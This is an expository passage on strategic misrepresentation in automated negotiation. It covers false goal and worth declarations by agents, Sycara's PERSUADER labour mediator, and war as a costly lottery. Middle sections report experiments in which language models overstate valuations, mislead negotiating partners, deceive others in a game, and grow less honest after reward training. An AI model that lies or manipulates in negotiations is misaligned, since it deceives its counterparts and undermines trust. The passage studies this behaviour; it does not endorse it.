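Both lies depend on somebody bringing about a result that the liar never asked for, or claimed not to need. This can happen with blocks, because moving one changes the table for everyone, but it cannot happen in every setting. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the blocks with postmen who exchange letters to shorten their rounds. A postman who hides a letter to make his round look shorter still has to deliver it himself, because nobody else knows about it.

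The same thing happens when the goals are compatible. Suppose the black block is in slot 1, the white block is in slot 2 and two gray blocks are stacked in slot 3. $A_1$ wants the black block in slot 2 on top of a gray one, and $A_2$ wants the white block in slot 1 on top of a gray one. A lone agent needs 8 operations to achieve either goal. Together, the agents can achieve both goals in 8 operations, with one agent doing 2 and the other 6. If each goal has a worth of 8, honest agents draw lots for the roles, and each expects a utility of 4.

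$A_1$ instead claims that any block will do as the base. Its apparent stand-alone cost drops to 2, since it could put the black block directly onto the white one, so it will now accept only the light role. But $A_2$ needs the white block in slot 1, so only a gray block can be the base in slot 2. $A_2$ does 6 operations and gains 2, while $A_1$ does 2 operations, gets exactly what it wanted and gains 6.

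Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not construct a mechanism that makes honesty about goals the best strategy in state-oriented domains. They cannot use the Clarke tax because their agents have no money.

In the two-swap encounter, designers could remove the incentive to declare a false goal by fixing the coin at one half in advance. An agent's declaration would then affect only what the agents do if that agent wins, so each would declare its real goal. Both would still expect 2. But if $A_1$'s goal were worth only 3, an even chance of winning would not justify its 2 operations, and it would refuse a deal that better odds could have made acceptable. A fixed coin also does not determine how two agents with compatible goals should divide their work.

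### Hidden worths: the strict and tolerant mechanisms

Zlotkin and Rosenschein make more progress when the goals are public and compatible but their worths are private. For example, two drivers at a junction may be able to tell from each other's lanes where they are heading, but not how much the other minds waiting. In the mechanisms they propose, each agent declares how much its goal is worth to it. If both declared worths cover the agents' stand-alone costs, the agents negotiate as usual. If only one does, that agent may carry out its own goal or make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If neither does, the strict mechanism ends the negotiation with no deal, while the tolerant one lets the agents continue.

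An agent wants to declare as little as possible without losing the deal. Let $c_i$ be its stand-alone cost, $w_i$ its true worth and $M$ the cost of the lightest role in the cheapest plan that meets both goals. When both agents stand to gain from cooperating, the suggested declaration is

$$\min\big(w_i, \max(c_i, M)\big).$$

In the encounter where both colored blocks need a gray base, $c_i = 8$ and $M = 2$. If each goal is really worth 12, both agents declare 8, share the work evenly and gain 8 each. An agent that declared less would hand control to the other, which could offer it only the 6-operation role and so reduce its gain to 6.

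Now let each goal be worth 6, so that neither agent would pursue it alone. If both declare 6, the strict mechanism blocks a joint deal that would have gained them 2 each. The tolerant mechanism allows that deal but gives each agent a reason to cheat by declaring a lower worth. If $A_1$ declares 2 while $A_2$ declares 6, the declarations exactly cover the 8 operations. $A_1$ gets the light role and gains 4, and $A_2$ gains nothing. If both declare 2, the total is only 4 and they get no deal.

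Zlotkin and Rosenschein examine nine cases, and the two mechanisms differ only in this one. An agent could safely exploit the tolerant mechanism, they add, only if it knew the other's worth and strategy. They write at one point that they have a truthful mechanism for hidden worths, but after working through the two mechanisms they conclude that agents have no incentive to declare their true worths. In most cases, agents understate their worths in a predictable way and still reach a deal.

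In other cases, such as the compromise encounter with the gray blocks, the understatement prevents a deal. The goals are worth 3 to $A_1$ and 6 to $A_2$. Each agent alone needs 2 operations, and meeting both goals takes 8. The suggested strategy for such encounters is to declare one's stand-alone cost plus half the shortfall, here 2 + 2 = 4, but never more than one's true worth. $A_1$ therefore declares 3 and $A_2$ declares 4. These total 7, one less than the 8 required, so the agents lose a deal that would have given each of them ½.

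Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture, but did not test, that such failures would disappear if the agents could also make semi-cooperative or multi-plan deals. This is plausible for the gray blocks, where a plain coin toss would give $A_1$ an expected ½ and $A_2$ an expected 2, and neither could improve its odds by misstating its worth. But the conjecture also covers deals that make the loser work, where an agent can improve its odds by declaring a lower worth, as with the decoy.

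### Refusing to go first

An agent can also improve its position without lying. In 2004 Weinberger and Rosenschein described the passive threat, in which an agent refuses the deal, lets the other act first, and then achieves its own goal from the resulting state.

Suppose a gray block lies on a white one in slot 1, and slots 2, 3 and 4 are empty. $A_1$ wants the white block in slot 3, and $A_2$ wants the gray block in slot 2. Alone, $A_1$ would need 4 operations, because it has to move the gray block out of the way, and $A_2$ would need 2. Together they need 4 operations instead of 6. With the stand-alone counts as the baseline, the product-maximizing rule splits the saving of 2 equally, so $A_1$ expects to do 3 operations and $A_2$ expects to do 1.

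If $A_1$ refuses and waits, $A_2$ will move the gray block itself as long as its goal is worth more than 2. $A_1$ then needs only 2 operations, one fewer than under the deal. $A_2$ cannot make the same threat. If it waited, $A_1$ could put the gray block in slot 4 without any extra operations, and $A_2$ would still have 2 operations to do.

When each agent's work would help the other, both may wait for the other to act. Suppose two agents want the same stack reversed, each values this at 12, and an agent working alone needs 8 operations. Sharing the work gives each a utility of 10. An agent that waits gets 12 if the other gives in and does all the work, but both get nothing if neither acts.

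In a true conflict, an agent has no basis for the threat, because the other agent's success hurts its chances. For example, the two robots that each want their own block on top have goals worth 12 and 6. A fair toss gives $A_1$ an expected 5. If $A_1$ refuses the toss and lets $A_2$ go first, $A_2$ puts the black block on the white one, and $A_1$'s cost of reaching its goal rises from 2 to 4.

The outcome depends on whether $A_1$ is allowed to take the finished stack apart. If it isn't, $A_1$ ends with nothing instead of 5. If it is, $A_1$ could rebuild the stack its own way and gain 8. But $A_2$ can foresee this, and it would lose 2 by building a stack that $A_1$ is about to dismantle. $A_2$ therefore has no reason to go first, so both robots wait and neither gets anything.

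The threat to wait fails even when the agents share a task. In the encounter with the shared stack and worths of 12, $A_1$ would prefer that $A_2$ do all 10 operations, after which $A_1$ could move the single block at a cost of 2 and gain 10. $A_2$ would then lose 10, so it would not start unless something protected its result. With that protection, $A_1$ would get nothing by waiting, compared with 3 from the semi-cooperative deal.

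### Truthful lotteries with language models

A lottery can make honesty optimal if it decides only the order in which agents choose. In random serial dictatorship, a random draw puts the agents in order, and each in turn receives the option it ranks highest among those left. An agent's ranking does not affect its place in the order, so a false ranking cannot get it an option it likes better. With two agents and one indivisible prize, this is a fair coin toss.

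In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether language models report their preferences honestly under this rule and four others. Five agents, such as job seekers, ranked five partners, and every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible. The experiment used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three market settings and five sets of preferences, with 100 trials for each combination.

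Under random serial dictatorship, a lottery, 99 to 100 percent of the models' reports were truthful. Earlier studies with people had found 40 to 60 percent, although their instructions differed. But the models were able and willing to misreport when a rule rewarded it. They often did so under the Boston mechanism, a school-assignment rule that can reward a false ranking, and when they did, they often obtained partners they ranked higher.

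However, agents did not always report truthfully when honesty was provably optimal. Lying also cannot help under top trading cycles, a rule in which participants exchange priorities, but Hoshino and colleagues found that Gemini's rate of truthful reports was mostly between 70 and 90 percent.

### How language models misstate what they want

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a false declaration of worth. Two copies of the same model discuss how to split 100 tokens. Each then states how much it values them and receives a share in proportion to its stated value. This is the same rule as a coin weighted towards the agent that cares more, so an agent can increase its share by overstating. The experimenters counted any overstatement of more than 10 percent as a lie. They ran 5,400 negotiations with six models, varying the instructions,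 the gap between the true values and the penalty for misstatement (0, 80 or 250).

The penalty had the largest effect on how often the models lied, about 2.2 times that of the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. Llama hardly responded to the penalty, with an effect about a seventh as strong as in the next least sensitive model. A designer who relies on fines to keep agents honest would need to check that the agents respond to them.

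Whether lying helps an agent is less clear for language models than for Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents. Across 3,270 negotiations in *PieArena* (2026) that ended in mutually beneficial deals, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent tended to get a share about 3.2 percentage points larger. The gain is small for so much lying, and the correlation does not show that the lies caused it.

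Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found no benefit from deception. Models playing a buyer and a seller bargained over cheap goods for up to six rounds, and in some trials only one of them knew the other's price limit. Another model rated the informed side's honesty about its own limit on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies and 1 means misleading but technically true. The averages for the five models tested ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. Yet the informed side always got less than half of the gains from trade. It opened with softer offers and conceded more, while the uninformed side often opened with a demand beyond the other's limit.

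The newest models also differ widely in how often they deceive. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one informed agent can warn the others about a "death room", GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6 percent of its runs as the informed agent, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-8B on its bargaining profit, it won better deals but became less honest, although the training never directly rewarded dishonesty. When they trained buyer and seller together, the bargaining became more aggressive and favored the seller, and the pair's total gains fell below those of the untrained model.

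## A labour dispute: goals that can be relaxed

In the encounters with blocks, an agent either reaches its goal or gets nothing. But a union that demands a 15 percent raise would still gain a good deal from a 10 percent raise. It may also change its mind about how much the raise matters compared with pensions or job security. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory of state oriented domains doesn't allow for partly met goals or changing priorities.

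In the 1980s Katia Sycara built PERSUADER, a program that mediates between a company and its local union. It grew out of her doctoral work at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Earlier planning programs for conflicting goals needed well-specified goals and known utilities. In *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation* (1988), Sycara dropped both requirements and treated negotiation as a series of proposals about how far each party should relax its goals.

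### Starting from an old contract

PERSUADER takes as input each side's demands on issues such as wages, pensions and seniority, along with facts about the parties and the economy. It produces a contract that both sides accept, or reports failure if they have not agreed after a certain number of proposals. This limit serves as a strike deadline.

The program relies on case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Sycara (1988), in *Patching up Old Plans*, describes the steps:

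1. Search a memory of past disputes for the most similar one. The industry counts most, so the best precedent is a contract signed by a direct competitor.
2. Adjust the old terms for differences between the two companies, such as the local cost of living.
3. Check the result against details of the current dispute, beginning with whether the company can afford it.
4. Search for past contracts with similar terms that failed, and fix the weakness in advance.
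5. Propose the contract. If a party refuses, try to persuade it, and amend the contract only when no arguments are left.

Labour relations have no strong causal theory from which a program could derive a good contract. A past settlement already reflects how the issues affect one another, and Sycara expected the parties to find a precedent more convincing than a rule.

*The Role of Experience in Common-Sense and Expert Problem Solving* (Kolodner, 1988), the final report of the project behind PERSUADER, describes two things the program can do when no useful precedent exists. It can build a contract directly from estimates of how much each side values each issue, or it can match the dispute to a more abstract type of problem. For a badly managed company, the general remedy is to put an overseer above the managers, which in a labour dispute could mean giving union members seats on the board.

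### The dispute at Thompson Inc.

One of Sycara's worked examples concerns Thompson Inc., a maker of airplane frames in Northern California.

| Issue | Union's demand | Company's position | Program's first proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 15% increase | No increase | 10.5% increase |
| Pensions | 7% increase | No increase | 3.5% increase |
| Subcontracting | None | Unlimited | For limited periods, if union members lose no work |
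| Promotions and layoffs | Strict seniority | Company's own criteria | Seniority together with ability |

The program finds no contract from a competitor. The closest match is from Baker Inc., an Oregon maker of car chassis. Baker's contract raised wages by 10 percent and pensions by 4 percent, and allowed subcontracting for limited periods. It has no terms for promotions and layoffs, so the program takes those from the contract of Schmidt Inc., which makes steel cases. Adjusting for industry and location brings the wage increase to 12 percent and the pension increase to 5 percent.

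Thompson cannot afford this package. Ironside Inc., a maker of truck frames, once had the same problem and passed the extra cost on to its customers. This works only if customers will tolerate higher prices. According to the program's data, buyers of airplane frames will, so the program does not change the figures. It then finds that Thompson has had losses of 3 percent in recent years. It has no precedent for that, so it applies a rule of thumb and cuts each increase by half the loss percentage, or 1.5 points. The increases fall to 10.5 and 3.5 percent.

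The program searches for past failures and finds a company that had used a similar subcontracting clause to avoid recalling laid-off workers. The arbitrator ruled against the union but described wording that would have protected it, which the program adds to the proposal.

Thompson objects to the seniority clause because many of its key employees are junior and would be laid off first. The program finds an earlier impasse with the same objection and copies its solution, which lets the company name key employees who are exempt from the seniority rule for layoffs. Sycara's account ends without giving the union's reply.

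The proposed raise of 10.5 percent is based on Baker's contract and Thompson's finances, so the same steps would have produced it even if the union had demanded 30 percent. Splitting the difference between the parties' demands of 0 and 15 percent would have given 7.5 percent. The settlement also relies on Thompson's customers, who are outside the negotiation but will pay for part of it.

### Changing what a party wants

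PERSUADER argues for a proposed contract before amending it, because an amendment that satisfies the objecting party may lose the other party's consent. When it does amend the contract, it looks for a change that raises the objecting party's satisfaction by more than it lowers the other party's.

Sycara described the arguments in an earlier paper, *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (1985), published under the name Sycara-Cyranski. The paper represents each party's goals as a tree. A company's tree has profits at the top. Below that are the means to profits, such as lower production costs and higher sales, and below those are further means, such as lower wages or more satisfied employees.

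An argument can change how important an issue seems to a party. Suppose a union rejects a wage offer, and the mediator replies that higher wages would make the company uncompetitive and lead to layoffs. If the union cares more about jobs than wages, it may lower its demand. An argument can also change how a party judges the offer. A union that thinks an extra 10 cents an hour for health benefits is too little may reconsider when it learns that similar unions have settled for the same or less.

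Such an argument can turn a refusal into an acceptance. Suppose a union scores a contract 4 out of 10 on wages and 9 out of 10 on job security, and accepts any contract with a weighted average of at least 6. If wages have a weight of 0.7 and job security 0.3, the average is 5.5 and the union refuses. If an argument about layoffs shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the average rises to 7 and the union accepts the same contract.

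Sycara-Cyranski sorted the arguments that labour mediators use into six types, from weakest to strongest:

1. An appeal to a universal principle, such as a decent standard of living.
2. A reason for departing from the industry norm, such as hazardous work.
3. An appeal to prevailing practice, meaning what similar companies and unions have agreed. Mediators use this type most often.
4. A counterexample from the party's own past contracts.
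5. An appeal to self-interest, such as telling a company that seniority rules reduce staff turnover.
6. A threat, such as a strike.

This is only a default order. An appeal to principle becomes stronger, for example, if the company cares about its public image.

A mediator can learn from a failed argument. In one example, the Yellow-Jackets textile company refuses to base promotions and layoffs on seniority. The mediator argues that seniority improves morale and so makes the plant more efficient. The company answers that many of its key employees are junior. The mediator now knows the obstacle and recalls a dispute in which the union exempted key employees in exchange for extra seniority for its own officers and stewards. The company accepts the same terms.

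### How Sycara tested the program

The disputes were hypothetical, and Kolodner describes the parties' feedback as simulated. The researchers consulted experts on how they mediate, so the program's method has some basis in practice. A reader's blog post, *Sycara (1991) Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (2009), notes that filling the case memory took nine months and drew on published arbitration awards, the labour relations literature and two human experts. The blogger also looked for an evaluation in several of Sycara's papers and found none.

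The worked examples show that the program could produce plausible contracts and arguments, but not whether a real union or company would accept them or how the program would compare with a human mediator. Simulation is an especially weak test of persuasion because the programmers decide how the simulated parties respond to an argument.

Later work has kept the basic design. *The Argumentative Mediator*, by Sierra, Lopez de Mantaras and Simoff, proposes a mediator that steps in when negotiation fails, asks the parties for their goals and arguments, and suggests solutions based on past experience. Experimenters have since used language models as mediators.

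### Worth functions over states

PERSUADER has no theorems about which compromise rational agents should choose. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, explains the general trade-off between game theory, which gives precise results under restrictive assumptions, and practical guides to negotiation, which need fewer assumptions but are harder to turn into programs.

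*Compromise in negotiation* takes the game-theoretic approach and gives each agent a worth function $W_i$, which assigns a value to every possible final state. If the two joint plans of a multi-plan deal end in states $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the coin selects the first plan with probability $q$, the deal's utility to agent $i$ is

$$q\big(W_i(f_1) - \text{Cost}_i(\delta_1)\big) + (1-q)\big(W_i(f_2) - \text{Cost}_i(\delta_2)\big).$$

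An all-or-nothing goal is the special case in which $W_i$ equals $w_i$ for every state in $G_i$ and zero for every other state. If $q = 1$, the agents settle on a single final state without a lottery, though that state may not be any agent's first choice.

Unlike the parties in PERSUADER, these agents never change how much they value each outcome, though an agent may accept less than it wants.

### A block in the middle

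Suppose a block can stand in any of five slots in a row. $A_1$ wants it in slot 1 and $A_2$ wants it in slot 5. Each agent values its preferred end at 10 and the far end at 0. The block starts beside the row, a position worth 0 to both agents. Placing it takes 2 operations whichever slot they choose, so the number of operations doesn't affect the comparison between slots.

If the agents toss a fair coin to choose between the two ends, each expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If they agree on the middle slot, each gets what that slot is worth to it. The table gives three possible worth functions. In each case, both agents use the same function, but each counts slots from its own end.

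| Own end | One slot away | Middle | Three slots away | Far end | Better deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 5 | 0 | Middle slot (8 against 5) |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Tie (5 against 5) |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Coin toss (5 against 2) |

In the first row, an agent loses little value in its first steps away from its own end, so both agents can compromise without losing much. In the third row, an agent loses half the value in the first step, and a compromise makes both agents take that loss. A toss between slots 2 and 4 gives each agent 7.25 in the first row, 5 in the second and 2.75 in the third, so it never beats the better of the other two deals.

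If an agent maximizes expected utility, valuing the middle slot at 8 means it is indifferent between that slot for certain and an 80 percent chance of the slot at its own end. Designers could therefore find out which deal is better by asking each agent whether it would swap the middle slot for a fair coin toss between the two ends.

The agents may answer differently. Suppose the middle is worth 8 to $A_1$ but only 4 to $A_2$, so $A_2$ would rather toss the coin. They can mix the two kinds of deal by choosing the middle with probability 5/6 and $A_2$'s end with probability 1/6. $A_2$ then expects 5, the same as from the coin, and $A_1$ expects about 6.7. This deal has the largest product of utilities among those that use only the middle and the two ends. The middle slot can improve on a toss between the ends whenever its values to the two agents add up to more than 10.

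The agents can also assign the work to even out an unequal compromise. If the middle is worth 8 to $A_1$ and 6 to $A_2$, $A_1$ can do both operations, which leaves each agent with 6.

A good compromise is also easier to enforce than a coin toss. An agent that loses the toss could move the block to its own end with 2 operations and gain 8. If the agents settle on a middle slot worth 8 to each, moving the block would make the result worth only 2 more to an agent, and the 2 operations would cancel that out, so neither gains by breaking the agreement.

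### Goals with no middle

Some goals lose all their value if an agent meets them only in part. The two robots with the white and black blocks have no use for an arrangement halfway between their goals, and governments often say the same about territory. Worth functions can represent such goals by giving the middle slot a worth of 0. The multi-plan deal still includes the coin toss, so the agents do not have to accept a worthless compromise.

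In *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (1991), Sycara suggested changing the problem instead. PERSUADER uses the relationships among the parties' goals to look for new ways to frame the issues. An exception for key employees, for example, creates a middle option between accepting and rejecting a seniority rule. In the Yellow-Jackets case, extra seniority for union officers adds a second issue, so each side can gain on one.

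A party's declared goal may also be only a means to what it really wants. Kolodner gives the example of two sisters who quarrel over an orange. Their mother proposes that each take half, but one sister complains that she needs the whole peel for baking. The mother then gives her the peel and the other sister the fruit to eat. Both sisters had asked for the whole orange, and those demands could not both be met, but their underlying goals were compatible.

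Bob Simpson's earlier program, MEDIATOR, was the project's first attempt to handle everyday disputes over a single object. Kolodner uses the orange dispute to show how a reasoner could learn from one dispute and apply the lesson to another, such as the claims of Egypt and Israel to the Sinai. The lesson helps only if the declared goals are means to other goals. If a robot's only goal is to have the white block on top, asking it why will not reveal a compromise.

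### Rigidity as a bargaining tactic

An agent may understate the value of a compromise to get better terms. Suppose the middle slot is really worth 8 to each agent, and the only options are the middle and the two ends. If both are honest, they choose the middle and each gets 8. If $A_1$ claims that the middle is worth only 4 to it, the product-maximizing rule compensates it with a 1/6 chance of its own end. Its real utility rises to about 8.3, while $A_2$'s falls to about 6.7.

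If both agents claim 4, the middle no longer seems better than a coin toss, and each expects only 5. An agent whose rival exaggerates would do better by being honest, which would get it 6.7. Pretending to be rigid therefore helps an agent only if the other does not do the same.

PERSUADER's use of precedents limits what a party can gain by exaggerating. An extreme demand does not raise the first proposal if the mediator takes its figures from other companies' contracts. The mediator can also cite the party's own record. A union that calls a 3 percent raise unacceptable has a weaker case if it signed for 2 percent last time. Neither method works well for a party with no comparable history, and a party's circumstances may have changed since its last contract.

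Kraus describes another approach, for information servers that negotiate over where to store data. Each server announces its private information, and the group punishes any server caught lying, which makes honest reports the better choice. This works only if the group can detect lies, and a server's records are easier to check than how much an agent minds a compromise.

### Persuasion and manipulation

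A mediator that can change what the parties value can make almost any settlement acceptable to them. In *Argumentation*, Sycara (1989) presents persuasion as a way to deliberately modify other agents' plans, goals and behaviour, so that agents who do not fully cooperate can still reach a solution.

The block example shows the problem. Suppose both agents value the middle slot at 2, and a mediator persuades them that it is worth 8, so they drop the coin toss and choose the middle. Each has gained 3 by the new values but lost 3 by the old ones. We cannot tell which figure is right from the agents' agreement alone, because the mediator produced it.

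The reason their values changed matters. If higher wages really would lead to layoffs, a union that learns this and lowers its demand is still pursuing its original goals, but with better information. Sycara-Cyranski's goal trees fit this defence, because most of the arguments appeal to something the party already wants, such as profits or secure jobs. The parties can also argue back, as the Yellow-Jackets company did, and can refuse any proposal.

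The defence fails if the argument is false, and PERSUADER selects arguments by how convincing they are. *Utility Theory in Conflict Resolution* (Sycara, 1988) uses utility theory to determine how effectively an argument will change a party's position, so a misleading argument could score as well as an honest one.

Threats raise a different objection, because they put pressure on a party without changing what it ultimately wants. In one of Sycara-Cyranski's examples, employees of a food-processing company threaten to leak news of health violations at the plant. The mediator's role is to convince the company that the employees will do it and that similar tactics have damaged other companies. Maybury (1993), discussing how a program might induce people to act, calls methods such as threat and coercion equally effective "but perhaps less ethical". A mediator that passes on a real threat gives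 the company information it needs, but also helps the employees pressure it.

Designers could guard against manipulation by adapting the test that Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues proposed for bets, which requires everyone to prefer an option under each person's beliefs. A mediator would then recommend a compromise only if both agents prefer it to the alternative under both their old and new values. The middle slot would fail this test if persuasion had raised its worth from 2 to 8, but pass if its worth had started at 6. The test would also block a compromise that looks better only because the agents have learned something true.

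## Territory that cannot be divided: why parties fight when a lottery would cost less

All the lotteries so far assume that agents keep their promises, which may not hold in disputes between states. A union can take a company to court for breaking their contract, but no court can make a government hand over a province it lost in a coin toss.

### War as a costly lottery

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight rather than settle, given that war is costly for both sides. He treats a war as a gamble over a territory worth 1. State A wins with probability $p$, and the two states bear costs $c_A$ and $c_B$ whoever wins. War is then worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. These values add up to less than 1, so both states would rather divide the territory than fight, as long as A's share is between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$.

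In Fearon's example, two players bargain over \$100. Either can start a war that costs each of them \$20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of it. War is worth \$50 − \$20 = \$30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than \$30.

If the prize cannot be divided, one side must get nothing, and that side would rather fight for an expected \$30. Fearon accepts this as a logically possible explanation of war but doubts that it explains many wars. States can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They can trade one issue against another. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts.

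If the two states draw lots with the same odds as the war, A gets the territory with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. Each does better than in a war by exactly the cost it avoids. In the example, each expects \$50 instead of \$30. A state that enjoys risk should also prefer the draw, because it is the same gamble without the cost of fighting.

### What the loser does next

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concludes from this lottery that indivisibility alone does not explain war. Both states always prefer some agreement to fighting, but they may be unable to commit to it. He compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is of little use if the losing party can go to court anyway.

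A state that has lost the draw gets 0 if it accepts the result. If A is the loser and fights, it gets $p - c_A$, so it fights whenever $p > c_A$. B fights after losing whenever $1 - p > c_B$. The lottery therefore holds without enforcement only if

$$c_A \ge p \quad\text{and}\quad c_B \ge 1 - p,$$

and adding these two conditions gives $c_A + c_B \ge 1$. The two sides' costs of war must together be at least as large as the value of the whole territory.

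| Cost of war to each side | War is worth | The lottery is worth, if both accept the result | Loser's gain from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$20 | \$30 | \$50 | \$30 |
| \$40 | \$10 | \$50 | \$10 |
| \$50 | \$0 | \$50 | \$0 |
| \$60 | −\$10 | \$50 | −\$10 |

If fighting costs \$20, the loser of the lottery will still fight, and the winner must fight too or give up its prize. If both sides foresee this, the lottery is worth no more to them than war. It can be worth more only if someone can impose a penalty of more than \$30 on a loser that attacks.

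Lotteries work less well in Powell's own model, in which war destroys a fraction $d$ of the territory's value. A therefore expects $p(1-d)$ from war and B expects $(1-p)(1-d)$. Only the victor suffers this loss, because the defeated state has no territory left. A state that has lost the draw therefore risks nothing by fighting, and it will fight if it has any chance of winning, however destructive the war. To deter it, war must also inflict losses on defeated states, such as casualties.

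Control of the territory may also change the odds of a later war. If the winner of the draw can fortify the territory until the loser's chance of taking it falls below 20 percent, the loser in the \$100 example no longer gains by attacking. But fortifying takes time, so the loser has a reason to attack before the work is finished. Powell finds the same mechanism in several kinds of war, where a state that expects to become weaker cannot rely on its rival to remain generous once the rival is stronger.

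Suppose a territory yields 100 units a year, war would permanently destroy a fifth of that yield, and A and B now have equal chances of winning. If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year. If it waits until A's chance has risen to 80 percent, it must concede 0.8 × 80 = 64 a year to avoid a war, which leaves it with 36. If B cares enough about the long run, it attacks now. If A's chance were to rise only to 70 percent, B would keep 44 and would prefer to wait. When states are very patient, the condition for war is $\Delta(1-d) > d$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in A's chance of winning and $d$ is the share of the yield that war destroys. This condition is the same whether or not the territory can be divided.

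### The Spanish throne and the holy places

Fearon's historical example of an indivisible issue is the Spanish throne. The war of 1870 between France and Prussia grew out of a plan to put Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of the Prussian king, on the throne. Fearon points out that two candidates could in principle have reigned in turn, but alternating kings would have violated so many conventions that no country could have made the arrangement work domestically.

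The last days before the war fit Powell's account better than one based on indivisibility. On 12 July 1870 Leopold's father withdrew his son's candidacy, so France had got its way over the throne. The French government then demanded a promise that the Prussian king would never support the candidacy again. He refused, and France declared war within a week. Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, had also helped cause the war by publishing an edited report of the refusal that made it look like an insult.

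Holy places seem to be a harder case. Powell reports that the political scientist Ron Hassner believes people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that this perception hinders a settlement. Hassner also argues that territory comes to seem more indivisible the longer a dispute over it lasts. Stacie Goddard traces the perception to how the parties justify their claims during bargaining.

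The hill in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Noble Sanctuary is one such place. One could physically divide it with a line or give each faith its own hours, but the parties' worth functions may assign little or no worth to these compromises. If Hassner and Goddard are right, that worth can change, though a long dispute tends to lower it.

Powell's lottery would still be available, but his argument assumes that the parties care only about who ends up with the site. Believers might find it offensive to draw lots for a holy place. The lottery is then better than war only if the parties mind the draw less than the costs of fighting. If the offence costs each side \$25 in the earlier example, the lottery is worth \$25 to each, which is less than the \$30 from war.

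### When each side expects to win

A lottery with the same odds as the war also requires the parties to agree on those odds. Suppose each side in the \$100 example believes that it has an 80 percent chance of winning. War then seems to be worth \$60 to each, and no split of \$100 gives both that much. A lottery has the same problem, because each side would demand at least a 60 percent chance. In general, if A puts its chance at $p$ and B puts its own at $r$, no deal is possible once

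$$p + r - 1 > c_A + c_B .$$

Fearon argues that two rational states with the same information should make the same estimate of a war's likely outcome, so if they disagree, at least one of them knows something the other does not. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know. But a state that expects better terms if it looks stronger has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so its rival has a reason not to believe it.

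War between two optimists works like the bet on rain, in which each robot expected to do better than with a fair coin. If the states could bet on the same event without fighting, each would expect \$80. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, proposes something similar in its 2026 research agenda. Agents who failed to reach a bargain would honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Both would have to trust the simulation, and something would still have to bind the loser to the result.

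Powell objects that private information explains some wars poorly. The two sides in a civil war usually understand each other's strength after a few years of fighting, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In 1939, learning more made war more likely, because the British government became less willing to accommodate Hitler's aims as it grew more certain of them.

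### A draw that enforces itself

Some lotteries need no enforcement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, with a desert between them where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. This is their Demand Game, with Aliceland's payoff first in each pair:

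| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army risks invasion, so each country does better with an army whatever the other does. When both have armies, only the four outcomes in the upper left remain. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war and each gets −3.

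Suppose the countries toss a fair coin in public, and the winner demands the desert while the loser refrains. The loser gets 0, but would get −3 if it demanded the desert too. The winner gets 2, but would get 1 if it also refrained. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, so it needs no enforcement, and each country's expected payoff is 1. If they instead play the game's only symmetric equilibrium without a coin, each demands the desert with probability 1/4. They then go to war one time in 16, and each country's expected payoff is only 0.75.

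If everyone sees the result of a lottery and nothing enforces the agreement, every outcome the lottery can select must be a Nash equilibrium. Once the result is public, each party knows what the others are supposed to do and will do its own part only if that is its best reply. A coin toss that sometimes required both countries to refrain would fail, because each would demand the desert instead to get 2 rather than 1. The promise to help the winner after a toss fails for the same reason.

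A mediator that tells each party only its own instruction can also use other outcomes, as Robert Aumann showed in 1974. Suppose the mediator tells both countries to refrain half the time and otherwise picks one at random to demand the desert. A country told to refrain thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other has been told to demand it. It expects 2/3 by obeying and 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3 by demanding the desert, so it obeys. Each country's expected payoff is still 1, but half the time both countries get something.

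### Safe Pareto improvements

A lottery appeals only to countries that do not expect to do better without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that two players who each expect the other to back down will both reject a fair lottery. Each may also claim to expect this in order to get better terms.

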